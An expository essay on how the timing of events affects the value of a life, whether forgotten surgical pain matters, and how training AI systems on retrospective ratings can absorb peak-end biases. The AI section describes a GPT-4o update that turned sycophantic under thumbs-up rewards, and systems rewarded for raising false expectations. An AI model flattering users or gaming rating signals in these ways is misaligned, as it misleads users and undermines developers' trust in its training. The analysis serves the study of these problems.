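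Piper points out that age itself may not be what matters. If people matured between the ages of two and five, we might care most about what they achieved then. Slote seems to accept this, since he describes his view as a preference for the goals typical of certain stages of life rather than for earlier or later times as such. On this reading, a success in middle age counts for more because it fulfils a mature ambition.

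### When later events change earlier ones

Velleman shares Slote's preference for the first politician but doubts that timing explains it. He imagines telling a man only that he will have ten years of political success, and asking whether he would prefer them in his thirties or his fifties. Velleman suspects that the man would not care unless he learned that the later success would follow a slow climb and the earlier one would come before a collapse.

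According to Velleman, later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, and so what they contribute to the value of a life. A politician's years of struggle may end when he wins an election, or when he wins the lottery and retires. Even if both make him equally well off from then on, the election makes his struggle worthwhile, while the lottery makes it irrelevant. The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) defines this narrative relation more exactly as one in which the later event limits what can truthfully be said about the earlier one and which emotions are appropriate towards it.

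Velleman's other main example is a marriage that is unhappy for ten years. In one life, it ends in divorce and the person immediately remarries happily. In the other, the couple work through their troubles and become happy together. Velleman stipulates that the person is equally well off at every moment in both lives. He still thinks the second life is better, because the bad years helped bring about the later happiness, whereas in the first life they were wasted.

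Later happiness does not make earlier bad years any less painful. Velleman holds that people have an interest in being well off at each moment and a separate interest in having a good life, and that the second can't be calculated from the first. He even thinks that some bad turns in a life can't be outweighed by any amount of happiness before or after them.

### Feelings and hopes

Critics reply that the order of events matters only because of how it affects people. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* reports an argument from the hedonist philosopher Fred Feldman. People whose lives are improving or declining may notice the trend and feel pleased or dismayed, and those feelings already count in the total. If they never notice it, Feldman thinks it implausible that the trend made their lives better or worse.

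This is a good reply to Velleman's marriage example. A person who considers ten years of marriage wasted will probably feel some regret, so it is hard to believe that the two lives are equally pleasant at every moment. But it doesn't refute Velleman, who could say that something already bad about the life justifies the regret. A book chapter also called *Well-Being and Time* sides with the critics, arguing that no period of life inherently counts for less than another and that narrative matters only when it affects experience.

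*It's Not the Slope that Matters* adds an explanation based on what people hope for. Its example is Benjamin Button, the F. Scott Fitzgerald character who is born old and grows younger. Suppose one Button lives in the normal direction and has 2 units of wellbeing in infancy, 5 in childhood, 10 as a young adult, 15 in middle age and 20 in old age. Another lives the same stages in reverse. Both lives add up to 52, but at any point either Button would rather have the rising life ahead of him and the worst years behind him.

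These preferences are about the future, and don't require the whole life to slope upwards. A man whose life has been getting worse would be glad if it started to improve, even though its shape would then be a V. When we compare the two lives from outside, neither has a past or a future, so the reason for preferring the rising one disappears.

The paper also describes a genie who offers to replace five years of past suffering with five happy years. It would be strange to refuse just because the change would flatten the upward slope of one's life. The example shows that a better shape is not worth giving up much wellbeing for, but not that shape is worth nothing, because someone who gave it a small value would also accept the offer.

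### Would Jen be better off without the extra years?

Trout's *Happy Endings and Illusions of Narrative Coherence* discusses the James Dean effect alongside Velleman's work. But Velleman's rising and falling lives contain equal amounts of wellbeing, whereas Jen's longer life adds five pleasant years to the shorter one. A person can therefore believe that order determines which of two equally happy lives is better and still think that Jen is better off living to 35.

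Slote's view gives no reason to prefer the shorter life. If each period of life has a positive weight, a pleasant year adds something to the total, even if its weight is small. Giving later years extra weight would increase the amount Jen's additional years add. Pleasant years can lower the value of a life only if they reduce the weight of the earlier ones, as they do in an average.

A decline could be bad in itself. Joshua Glasgow argues that losses make a life worse, beyond the lower wellbeing they lead to. But he also suggests that the shape of a sequence always matters less than the difference in value between its first and last moments. If each year counts as one moment, Jen's fall from 9 to 4 would take away less than 5 points, while the extra years would add 20. Frances Kamm objects to declining lives because each new period brings less good than the ones before. She recognises that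 the total still grows. She argues that a rising life would be better, which doesn't mean that an earlier death would be.

Velleman's view leaves the most room for preferring the shorter life. He compares deciding when to die to deciding how to end a story, and thinks a person may reasonably be willing to die even with a few more good weeks or months ahead. Five more years could ruin Jen's life story if she spent them betraying her friends or destroying work she had cared about. But people who read about her learned only that she became less happy. Nothing in the description changed the meaning of her first 30 years, and in both versions she died in a sudden crash, which is hardly a fitting end to a story.

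The case for letting some patients die sooner does not apply to Jen either. *Sleep softly*, an article on the value of dying well, argues that an earlier death can be better when living longer would add nothing meaningful. One of its examples is Alfie Evans, a child whom doctors kept alive in intensive care for more than a year with no apparent chance of improvement. Jen's additional years were pleasant, so they did add something.

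Most people think that an early death harms someone by taking away the good years they would have had. *Epicureanism and euthanasia* calls this the deprivationist account and argues against using it to show that death can benefit a suffering patient. If the account is right about Jen, the crash at 30 deprived her of five pleasant years. The opposite view strangely implies that a paramedic who saved her from that crash would have made her life worse, and that keeping a prisoner alive for five more years of moderate misery would have improved his life, even if nothing good came of those years.

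## Whether forgotten pain matters

Before a colonoscopy or a dental operation, doctors often give patients midazolam, a sedative that relieves anxiety and temporarily stops people from forming lasting memories. A lightly sedated patient can answer questions, follow instructions and complain of pain, then remember none of it an hour later. If only remembered utility counts, the pain did not make this patient worse off.

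The drug prevents a memory from forming rather than erasing one. *Midazolam, hippocampal function, and transitive inference* explains that the drug impairs the hippocampus, a part of the brain that binds the features of an event together. The patient feels the instrument and hears the doctor's voice, but the brain doesn't store these sensations as an event the patient can recall. Pain relief and general anaesthesia work differently.

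| Drug | During the procedure | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Local anaesthetic | Awake, with no feeling in the treated area | Remembers the procedure |
| Morphine | Awake, and either free of pain or no longer bothered by it | Usually remembers the procedure |
| Midazolam, light dose | Responsive, and possibly in pain | Remembers little or nothing |
| General anaesthetic | Unconscious | Has no experience to remember |

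### What sedated patients feel

Light doses of midazolam do little to relieve pain. The review *Dexmedetomidine versus Midazolam in Procedural Sedation* says that the drug can make pain feel worse, and that doctors generally agree they should not sedate a conscious patient without separate pain relief. *Midazolam for sedation before procedures in adults and children* pooled two trials with 190 patients and found no significant difference in discomfort between patients who did and didn't receive midazolam, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a large benefit.

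Most patients in the 2003 colonoscopy trial received midazolam, usually in small doses, and more than four in five received meperidine, an opioid painkiller. They still reported severe pain during the procedure and could rate their discomfort afterwards, so midazolam had not erased their memories of it.

Andreassen, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *Remimazolam for procedural sedation in the emergency department*, reported amnesia that was closer to complete. They followed 103 patients at a Danish hospital who received remimazolam, a shorter-acting relative of midazolam, mostly while staff put back dislocated joints or straightened broken bones. Staff saw signs of pain, such as moaning, grimacing or waking up, in 41% of the patients. Ten minutes after waking, all but two patients said they didn't remember any pain.

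Andreassen and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that the vast majority of patients had adequate pain relief, because a patient who moans and then forgets may have been in severe pain. Moaning doesn't prove severe pain either, since a deeply sedated patient's reactions may exaggerate what the patient feels. *Effects of sedation on subjective perception of pain intensity* reports that people felt less pain under deep sedation with midazolam or propofol than under moderate sedation, while their bodies' automatic responses stayed the same. The best evidence would come from asking patients during the procedure, while they could still answer.

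### Awake, paralysed and unable to remember

In the 1940s, some doctors mistook curare for a general anaesthetic. Curare paralyses the muscles but does not relieve pain. Patients lay still during major surgery, then complained that they had felt every cut. Dennett (1978) recounts in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* that the doctors didn't believe them, perhaps because most of the patients were infants and small children. The doctors changed their minds only after a colleague took curare himself and confirmed what the patients had described.

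Dennett then imagines adding a second drug, which has no effect during the operation but later erases all memory of it. The patient is awake and in agony, cannot move or speak, and does not complain afterwards. Dennett thinks most people would reject this mixture as a substitute for general anaesthesia, even if it were cheaper and safer.

Dennett mainly asks how anyone knows that real anaesthetics aren't like this. Anaesthetists do use paralysing drugs, and some of their other drugs impair memory, so a patient who lies still and later doesn't complain may still have felt pain. His answer relies on what the drugs do in the brain. General anaesthetics suppress the reticular formation, which normally rouses the cortex, so signals from the injury reach the cortex but die out without their usual effects. This gives a reason, independent of the patient's memory, to believe that the patient felt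 no pain.

Drugs that impair memory are also unreliable. An anaesthetist told Dennett that doctors sometimes gave scopolamine when they suspected a patient had been awake during surgery, "to get us off the hook", but that it didn't always work. In *Amnesia after Midazolam and Ketamine Sedation in Children*, Viana, Moterane and colleagues (2021) found that many children sedated for dental treatment had amnesia, but some could describe the treatment in detail.

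### The pain at the time

Suppose two patients have the same operation without anaesthetic, suffer equally throughout, and wish equally strongly for the pain to stop. Afterwards, a doctor gives one of them a drug that erases the memory. If forgetting made the pain less bad when it occurred, the drug would have to relieve pain that was already over.

A doctor quoted in Philosophy Now's *Iatrogenic Torture* took the opposite view, telling a patient that "if you don't remember it, it didn't happen". The patient replied that nobody remembers anything after death, so by this reasoning no pain in life would matter. The doctor answered that, strictly speaking, dead people don't fail to remember things. This answer has an odd result in a case from AskPhilosophers (2005), in which a woman is terrified for an instant and then dies. On the doctor's view, her terror happened if she died straight after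 it, but didn't happen if she survived and forgot it.

### Reasons to give forgotten pain less weight

Someone can accept that forgotten pain hurts just as much and still think it matters less overall, because remembered pain often does further harm. *What is the level of evidence for the amnestic effects of sedatives* notes that memories of distressing treatment play a significant part in dental phobias. If an operation causes 100 point-minutes of pain and the memory later causes another 50 of dread, forgetting removes only the 50, a third of the total. This is a good reason to give a memory-impairing drug along with pain relief, but not instead of it.

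Forgetting also has drawbacks. Someone who is afraid of dentists may need to remember a bearable visit to become less afraid. A patient who can't remember a painful procedure can't use the experience when deciding whether to have it again, and won't complain, so the hospital has less reason to improve the procedure.

Another argument is that pain matters because it interferes with people's plans. A forgotten hour of painful surgery changes no later decision and interrupts little more than an hour under general anaesthetic would. However, the patient urgently wants the pain to stop during that hour. Most people would also want to avoid an hour of severe toothache on a day when they had no plans.

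The most ambitious argument concerns how the person who suffers is connected to the person who wakes up. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes writers who think that a "double dose of amnesia" is as good as an anaesthetic. The patient would have no memory of their earlier life while suffering, and would later forget the suffering too. The person on the operating table might then seem as separate from the patient as a stranger.

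Parfit calls this claim controversial and points out that it doesn't apply to patients who keep their earlier memories during the operation and forget the operation only afterwards. If we had reason to care only about pain we would later remember, someone who knew he was about to die would have no reason to mind learning that his death would be painful.

Even if the sufferer counted as a stranger, the pain would still matter. As Parfit says in another context, "A pain is no less painful because it is someone else's." A weak connection might give the patient less self-interested reason to care about the pain, but it would make the pain harder for the surgeon to justify, because one person would suffer for an operation that benefited another.

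Some people nevertheless aren't afraid of pain they expect to forget. The economist Schelling (1980) recalls in *The Intimate Contest for Self-command* that when his wife gave birth after two hours on a barbiturate, someone remarked that the drug only kept her from remembering the pain and didn't reduce it. He found it strange that the prospect of such pain could no longer scare him. A patient who feels this way might reasonably choose light sedation for a faster recovery, but one who expects to feel nothing has not agreed to be in pain and then forget it.

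### An operation that is already over

Another of Parfit's cases seems to show that forgotten pain hardly matters. A patient wakes in hospital, where surgeons perform a safe but very painful operation without anaesthetic and then give a drug that removes the memory. The nurse can't remember which of two patients he is. Either he suffered for ten hours yesterday, or he will suffer for one hour later today. Parfit would much prefer to be the patient who suffered for ten hours yesterday, and thinks most people would too.

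Parfit gives the patient amnesia to make the comparison fair. The patient has no memories of future pain, so Parfit removes his memories of past pain as well. Whether the pain is past or future, the patient believes that he suffers at some time and can imagine how bad it is. To show that the preference doesn't depend on forgetting, Parfit adds a second case in which the patient remembers yesterday's pain but not how long it lasted.

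| Case | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's pain forgotten | 10 hours yesterday | 1 hour later today |
| Yesterday's pain remembered | 5 hours yesterday | 2 hours yesterday and 1 hour later today |

In both cases, Parfit prefers the first possibility, although it contains more pain. Philosophers call this attitude a bias towards the future. What matters to him is whether the pain is over, rather than whether it is forgotten. He reports that he can remember three days of severe pain in 1979 without any distress, yet he would be alarmed to learn that he would be in pain later today, even if he knew he would forget it.

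People don't treat other people's past pain the way they treat their own. Parfit imagines an exile who hears that his dying mother faces months of suffering, and learns a day later that she has already suffered and died. He would still be deeply distressed. If past pain didn't matter, this reaction would be a mistake, and Parfit finds that hard to believe.

### Is the bias rational?

*Parfit on Pains, Pleasures, and the Time of Their Occurrence* (2002) described bias towards the future as rarely discussed, but philosophers have since argued about it at length. Temporal neutralists hold that the timing of a pain should make no difference to how much a person cares about it, and they try to show that this bias can lead people into bad choices.

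In one such case, a patient will have either a four-hour operation on Tuesday or a two-hour operation on Thursday. She doesn't know which. If she has the Tuesday operation, a drug will prevent her from remembering it. On Monday, the hospital offers to shorten the Tuesday operation by 29 minutes if she lets it lengthen the Thursday one by 30. She accepts because she dislikes risk and the change makes the two possibilities more alike.

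On Wednesday, still unsure whether she has had the operation, she gets a second offer from the hospital. If her operation is still to come, the hospital will shorten it by 29 minutes. If it is over, she will have 30 minutes of extra pain on Thursday. Counting only future pain, she faces either no pain or two and a half hours of it. The offer brings these possibilities closer together, so she accepts again.

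| | Total pain with the Tuesday operation | Total pain with the Thursday operation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither offer | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Monday's offer only | 3 hours 31 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Both offers | 4 hours 1 minute | 2 hours 1 minute |

Whichever operation she has, she suffers a minute longer than if she had refused both offers. Someone who dislikes risk but counts past and future pain equally would have refused the second offer, because it moves the two possible totals of pain further apart. The example depends on both her dislike of risk and her bias, so a defender of the bias can blame the combination. In *Agency, Experience, and Future Bias*, Kauppinen argues that such cases justify only a limited rejection of the bias.

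Even if the bias is rational, it can't justify using amnesia in place of pain relief. A doctor chooses the drugs before the operation, when all the pain is still in the future and can be prevented, though the patient will feel relieved the next day that it is over.

### Infants who will not remember

Adults can't recall being newborn, but early pain can still affect how children react to later pain. In 1997, Taddio and colleagues found that boys circumcised as newborns reacted more strongly than uncircumcised boys to routine vaccinations months later.

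Parents who choose circumcision may differ from other parents in ways that explain the difference between the groups. If the earlier pain did have an effect, the boys needn't have remembered it, because an injury can also make the nervous system more sensitive.

Adults under midazolam might also keep some trace of pain they can't recall, since the drug impairs conscious memory much more than other kinds. Zhang and Vogt (2023) describe a test of this in *Psychometric and next day electrodermal activity data from an experiment*. Lightly sedated volunteers heard words, a third of them paired with painful shocks, and the next day the researchers measured how much the volunteers' skin sweated when they heard the words again. The report gives no statistical test of the difference in sweating between the shock-paired words and the others. The measure may also be too weak to detect such a trace,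 because Citro, Norton and colleagues (2020), in *Psychometric and electrodermal activity data from an experimental paradigm of memory encoding*, found no reliable next-day responses in a related experiment, even to words paired with shocks.

A doctor therefore can't assume that forgotten pain is harmless. But pain is worth preventing even if it has no later effect. Pain relief during a circumcision is worth giving because it spares the boy pain at the time, even if it doesn't reduce his reaction to later vaccinations.

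## Training AI systems on ratings given after the fact

Someone who gives a chat with an AI system four stars out of five after it ends is making a retrospective evaluation, like a patient who rates a colonoscopy an hour later. Developers train AI systems on such ratings. If the ratings depend mostly on the best moment of a chat and on how it ended, training could improve those moments while the rest of the conversation stays poor or gets worse.

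### From a rating to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first collect people's judgements of what a system did and use them to train a reward model, a program that predicts those judgements. The system then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model because people could never rate all the answers that training requires. If people's ratings are systematically biased, the reward model can learn the bias too.

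Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, give the standard formulas. For a rating v, the reward model assigns a reward r to each step, adds up the rewards and compares the total with the rating:

error = (v − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ))².

If someone rates a four-turn conversation 8 and the model assigns the turns rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 1, the total is 6 and the squared error is 4. Training adjusts the model to reduce this error across thousands of examples. The same formula can use 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.

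*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) instead estimates the probability of each possible rating and uses the expected rating as the reward. If the ratings 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the reward is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.3. With only a thumbs-down (0) and a thumbs-up (1), the reward is the probability of a thumbs-up.

People can also compare two interactions and say which was better. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, converts the total rewards of the two interactions, R_A and R_B, into the probability that a person prefers B:

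P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R_B − R_A))).

The number β describes how consistently people choose the option with the higher reward. When β is 0, they choose at random, and when it is very large, they almost always choose the option with the higher reward. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible.

### Two conversations

Suppose a user would rate the four turns of conversation A as 6, 6, 6 and 6, and those of conversation B as 2, 2, 9 and 8. In A, the system is steadily useful. In B, it misunderstands the question twice, then solves the problem very well and finishes with a helpful summary. The last column gives the probability that people prefer B if β is 1 and they judge by the score in that row.

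| Score | A | B | Probability that B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 24 | 21 | 5% |
| Mean | 6 | 5.25 | 32% |
| (Peak + end) / 2 | 6 | 8.5 | 92% |

The percentages depend on the rating scale. If the user rated turns from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, the peak-end gap would shrink from 2.5 to 0.25 and B would win only 56% of the time. That is still more than half, so a reward model trained on these choices would give B the higher reward.

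An algorithm that did nothing but maximise this reward would make every conversation like B. Developers usually restrain the algorithm by penalising the system for moving far from its earlier behaviour. Under a common form of this penalty,

new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(reward / penalty strength).

If the system originally produced A and B equally often, it would produce B 92% of the time after training with a penalty strength of 1, and 99% of the time with a strength of 0.5. If people had judged by the mean, it would produce B 32% and 18% of the time, so the same method would make the system steadier.

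The reward also determines which parts of B are worth improving. If the reward is the mean, raising any turn by one point adds 0.25. If it follows the peak-end rule, raising the third or fourth turn by one point adds 0.5, while raising either of the first two by one point adds nothing. The conversation 8-8-9-8 gets the same peak-end score as 2-2-9-8, although their means are 8.25 and 5.25. Collecting more ratings wouldn't correct this, because ratings that follow the rule exactly contain no information about the first two turns.

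Real training would probably produce a weaker effect. People's overall ratings also reflect the average quality of a conversation, and a user who gets two bad answers may leave before getting a good one. Developers also collect many ratings of single replies, which don't require raters to summarise a series of turns.

### How people rate chatbots

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on how people combine their judgments of individual turns into an overall rating. Paid online workers chatted with one of four chatbots, each side sending six messages. They marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on similar questions. Marks for later turns generally predicted the final ratings more strongly, which the researchers called a possible recency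 bias.

If people had averaged the turns, all six should have had about the same weight. But the early turns were mostly greetings, which give people little to judge. Someone who marks the last reply as engaging may also be reacting to the whole conversation so far. The analysis had no separate measure of the best turn, and the workers gave their final ratings immediately. The chatbots were also far less capable than current ones, so their good and bad turns may have differed in kind from those of current chatbots.

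Larger samples come from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built chatbots for Amazon's voice assistant. *Tartan* (Larionov, Kaden and colleagues, 2018) describes a chatbot whose conversations could end in two ways. When Amazon's software detected that a user wanted to stop, it ended the conversation at once. In other cases, the team's script asked whether the user wanted to stop, then said a friendly goodbye. Users rated the conversations with the goodbye 11% higher.

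The team credited the goodbye, saying the two groups of conversations were otherwise indistinguishable. But the ending depended on what the user said rather than on random assignment, and a user who snapped "stop" may already have been annoyed.

Larionov and colleagues also trained a program on 15,576 conversations to predict users' ratings. Its typical error was 1.04 points when it used the whole conversation, 1.24 with only the second half and 1.44 with only the first. The second half was more informative, but the researchers noted that the first half followed a more fixed structure and that a breakdown that makes a user leave must come at the end. Users who said at the start that they felt great gave ratings more than 1.4 points higher, on average, than those who said they were unhappy.

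These ratings only approximate remembered utility. Another team's paper, *Sounding Board* (2018), reports that Amazon asked users, "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" A user might have enjoyed a chat and still not want another. Users rated only 43% of that team's conversations, so a reward model trained on the ratings would learn nothing directly from the other 57%.

Some evidence suggests that peaks also affect ratings. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), annotators read other people's conversations with systems that recommend things, rated them and explained their ratings. Many mentioned the user's experience in the final turns, or at least one successful exchange. However, people can be wrong about what influenced them, and a reader may weigh a conversation differently from the person who had it.

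Studies comparing users' average feeling during a chat with their ratings have given conflicting results. *Viola* (2021), a paper on another Alexa Prize chatbot, reports no correlation between users' ratings and the average emotion that software detected in their voices. Larionov and colleagues analysed users' words instead and found that more positive language went with higher ratings. *Viola*'s result could mean that average feeling has little influence on ratings, or that the software measured feelings inaccurately.

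There is little evidence about duration either. *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024) compared an ordinary chatbot with three versions set to hold short, medium and long conversations. For questions that suited a conversation, average satisfaction was 3.64 with the ordinary chatbot and 3.44, 3.57 and 4.33 with the short, medium and long versions. Only the long version scored significantly higher than the ordinary chatbot (p = 0.041). Longer conversations may also have produced better answers, so the comparison can't show how people weigh length itself.

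None of these studies separates the effects of the opening, the peak and the ending from that of average quality. An experimenter could do so by having people ask a chatbot several unrelated questions and randomly varying whether the best answer came first, in the middle or last. The answers would be identical, so any difference in the final ratings would have to come from their order. Cockburn and colleagues used this design for dragging tasks, but ratings of a chatbot also depend on things like whether people trust its answers.

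The direction of a bias could also depend on when people give their ratings. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014), summarising earlier experiments, says that recent information usually has more influence when people respond soon afterwards, and early information when they respond after a long enough delay. The garage-sale experiments found almost the reverse: people preferred early treasures when asked immediately, but not the next day. A developer therefore can't assume that asking immediately favours good endings, or that waiting favours good openings.

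### Models that add up the steps

Metz and colleagues' formulas treat a person's judgement of an interaction as a sum over its steps. This sum is total utility, and people's overall judgements often differ from it. A reward model built this way can still reproduce part of the peak-end rule by exaggerating the value of excellent turns. For example, if it squares the value of each turn, A scores 36 + 36 + 36 + 36 = 144 and B scores 4 + 4 + 81 + 64 = 153, so B ranks higher.

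Squaring can't reproduce the effect of an ending. The series 9-8-2-2 has the same values as B, and therefore the same sum of squares, but its peak-end score is only 5.5. To distinguish the two, the model needs information about where each turn came in the conversation.

Researchers dropped the sum-of-steps assumption several years ago. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) let the reward for a step depend on what happened before it. *Preference Transformer* (Kim and colleagues, 2023) also gave steps different weights, learned from people's choices. Reward models for chatbots commonly score a whole exchange at once, so they don't need to add up turns either.

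This flexibility helps a reward model predict people's ratings more accurately, which is an advantage if the ratings are the right standard. If people neglect two bad turns because of a good ending, a more accurate model will also give those turns too little weight. The additive model would fit the ratings less well but might, by accident, give the bad turns some of the weight that people left out.

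The training algorithm can introduce a bias of its own. In the simulation by Veselý and colleagues, the rewards were correct, but the learning program overvalued a path with one large reward. They argue that developers should therefore treat the choice of training method as a theoretical question as well as a practical one. Nobody has shown that this bias adds to any bias in human ratings.

### New methods for learning from ratings

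Some recent methods still rely on summed rewards. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had people watch clips of simulated robots and sort them into rating classes. At each step of training, their method takes one clip from each class, predicts its total reward and ranks the clips by these totals. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted ranks and the person's ratings. If a person rates three clips 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67.

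Eight people rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. Robots that learned from these ratings did better with the new method than with an earlier one. On the hopping task, for example, they scored an average of 1,410 with the new method and 724 with the earlier one.

The study can't show whether people judged the clips by adding up the steps. The researchers had told participants that staying near the target throughout a clip was better than reaching it several times, and that this was better than reaching it once and leaving, so the instructions themselves gave participants a reason to consider duration. Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar total scores, but they could have done so because they followed the peak-end rule or because they cared about something the score left out.

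Kharyal and colleagues show that the method still learns the correct order when ratings contain many random mistakes, as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. A shared bias can break this condition. If the mean is the correct standard, A is better than B, but people who follow the peak-end rule will rate B higher on average, and adding more of these raters will not change that.

As is usual in reinforcement learning, the method also gives later steps slightly less weight than earlier ones, which is the opposite of an end effect. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fourth turn of a conversation would have 73% of the weight of the first.

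Metz and colleagues tested a wider range of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, and found that several kinds could train simulated robots well. But they generated all the feedback by computer from the robots' true rewards, and the errors they added were random. Their simulated raters had no tendency to favour peaks or endings, so the experiments can't show how well the methods would work with people who do.

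### Key moments and corrections

Other researchers have used the peak-end rule as a reason to collect less data. *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to reduce the work of recording how people's feelings change during an activity such as a video game. People normally watch a recording of the whole session and report their feelings throughout. Instead, a program predicts from the game data where a player's feelings changed sharply. The player labels only those stretches, and the program fills in the gaps by interpolation. In a study with 25 people, this reduced the workload and increased their confidence without lowering the quality of the annotations, though it saved time only under some conditions.

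The peak-end rule gives little support for skipping the other moments, because it describes how people summarise an experience, and these annotations are meant to record how the experience felt throughout. Moon and colleagues cite Scharbert and colleagues as evidence of a strong peak-end bias, but in that study the average had more weight than the peak or the end. The comparison with full annotation is a better justification. A developer who wanted to add up how each moment felt would still need to check the gaps, because a straight line between two exciting moments could hide a long dull stretch.

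People can also give feedback by stepping in when a system goes wrong. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and moved objects. They wanted to infer how these people had valued the robot's behaviour before each correction. In one model, the behaviour's value to the person fell steadily until the correction. In another, inspired by the peak-end rule, it rose to a peak and then dropped.

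They tested how well each model could infer the person's goal and predict how soon the person would intervene. Lower numbers are better, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Assumption | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting the time of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 0.159 ± 0.027 | 0.938 ± 0.027 seconds |
| Peak and drop | 0.239 ± 0.064 | 1.109 ± 0.027 seconds |

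The peak-and-drop assumption did worse than steady decline on both tests. Wang and Fitzgerald don't report a significance test comparing them, but their intervals overlap slightly for inferring the goal and are well apart for predicting the time. A third model, which combined steady decline with information from the corrections, was significantly better than peak and drop on both tests, but not significantly better than steady decline alone.

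This result provides little evidence about the peak-end rule as an account of memory, because the people were reacting to a robot in front of them and nobody asked them to summarise a finished episode. The peak-and-drop model also had to estimate where each peak lay, which made accurate prediction harder. But corrections have an advantage over final ratings for training, because they show when something went wrong. In conversation B, a user who corrected the first misunderstanding would provide information that a high final rating might conceal.

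### When approval misleads

Feedback can mislead training even when it concerns a single reply. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

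The model did well in OpenAI's standard pre-release tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests a peak-end effect. Users were rating individual replies, and the problem was that they sometimes approved of ones that weren't good for them. The update combined several changes, so the account doesn't show how much harm the thumbs-up data would have done alone. It does show that a system can get worse by its developer's own standards while getting better at winning immediate approval. A bias towards peaks or endings would be harder to notice, because each reply might look fine when a tester read it separately.

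### Changing when and how people rate

The obvious remedy is to ask for ratings during the conversation. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) takes this approach, using the original users' judgements of individual turns. It argues that a score for a whole conversation can dilute the few turns that decide whether the user is satisfied. The peak-end rule suggests the opposite problem, that such turns count too much towards the score. Rating each turn would help with both problems, because a developer could see which turns were good and decide how to weight them.

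Rating each turn takes more effort than rating the whole conversation once, and it can interrupt the conversation. It can also miss faults that no single reply reveals, such as repetition or contradiction. Smith and colleagues found that the best method depended on which chatbots they were comparing. When one chatbot often gave replies that made little sense in context, choosing between two replies at every turn showed the difference most clearly. When two chatbots differed mainly in size, ratings of the whole conversation did slightly better. Combining ratings of single turns with a final rating revealed reliable differences a little faster than final ratings alone, and much faster than ratings of single turns alone.

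Developers who collect ratings of turns must choose how to combine them. If they add the ratings, a fifth turn rated 2 raises the total for conversation A from 24 to 26, so the system may learn to prolong conversations with mediocre replies. If they take the mean, the same turn lowers the score from 6 to 5.2, and the system may learn to stop early even when the user needs more help. The choice depends partly on whether the score should reflect the user's experience moment by moment or the user's own verdict on the conversation.

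Delayed ratings give people time to reflect, but they slow down training and probably reduce the number of replies. A delay may also have no effect on people who have already given a rating, since people who judged the boxes early in the garage-sale study kept their preference. A developer who wants to measure the effect of a delay would therefore need to ask some users only once, days later.

Asking more specific questions takes less effort. Scharbert and colleagues found that people's answers followed the true average most closely when the question asked for an average. A chatbot could similarly ask how many of its answers were useful, or whether the user had to repeat anything. In conversation B, honest answers would show how the first two turns went. But training will then favour whatever the questions cover, so a system could learn to keep users from repeating themselves by giving vague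 answers that nobody bothers to challenge.

*Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, 2022) found that more agreeable people gave conversations higher ratings. If someone adds a point to every score, the gap between two conversations stays the same, so asking that person to compare them removes the effect of their generosity. Comparing them doesn't remove a peak-end bias. In the example, A leads by 0.75 points if people judge by the mean, but B leads by 2.5 if they follow the peak-end rule.

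Developers can also wait to collect ratings until people know the consequences. Suppose a shopping assistant tells a customer that a television has a feature it lacks. The customer may rate the chat highly and discover the mistake only after buying the television. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ratings given too early reward a system for making people expect a good outcome, whether or not they get one. Their method shows raters a simulated outcome before collecting feedback. In tests involving shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, systems trained this way served users better than systems trained on immediate feedback.

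Simulation avoids months of waiting, but it can only help with the consequences it includes. Feedback based on outcomes can also penalise good advice that turned out badly by chance. It doesn't solve the problem of summarising either, because a customer who knows that the television works may still forget two confusing answers at the start of the chat.

Developers can limit the more expensive methods to a sample of conversations. They could ask a small random sample of users to rate each turn and a separate sample to rate only the whole conversation, so that rating the turns doesn't change the final judgement. If similar conversations with poor openings and strong endings got high overall ratings but low average ratings for their turns, the developers would know that their reward model was likely to favour conversations like B.
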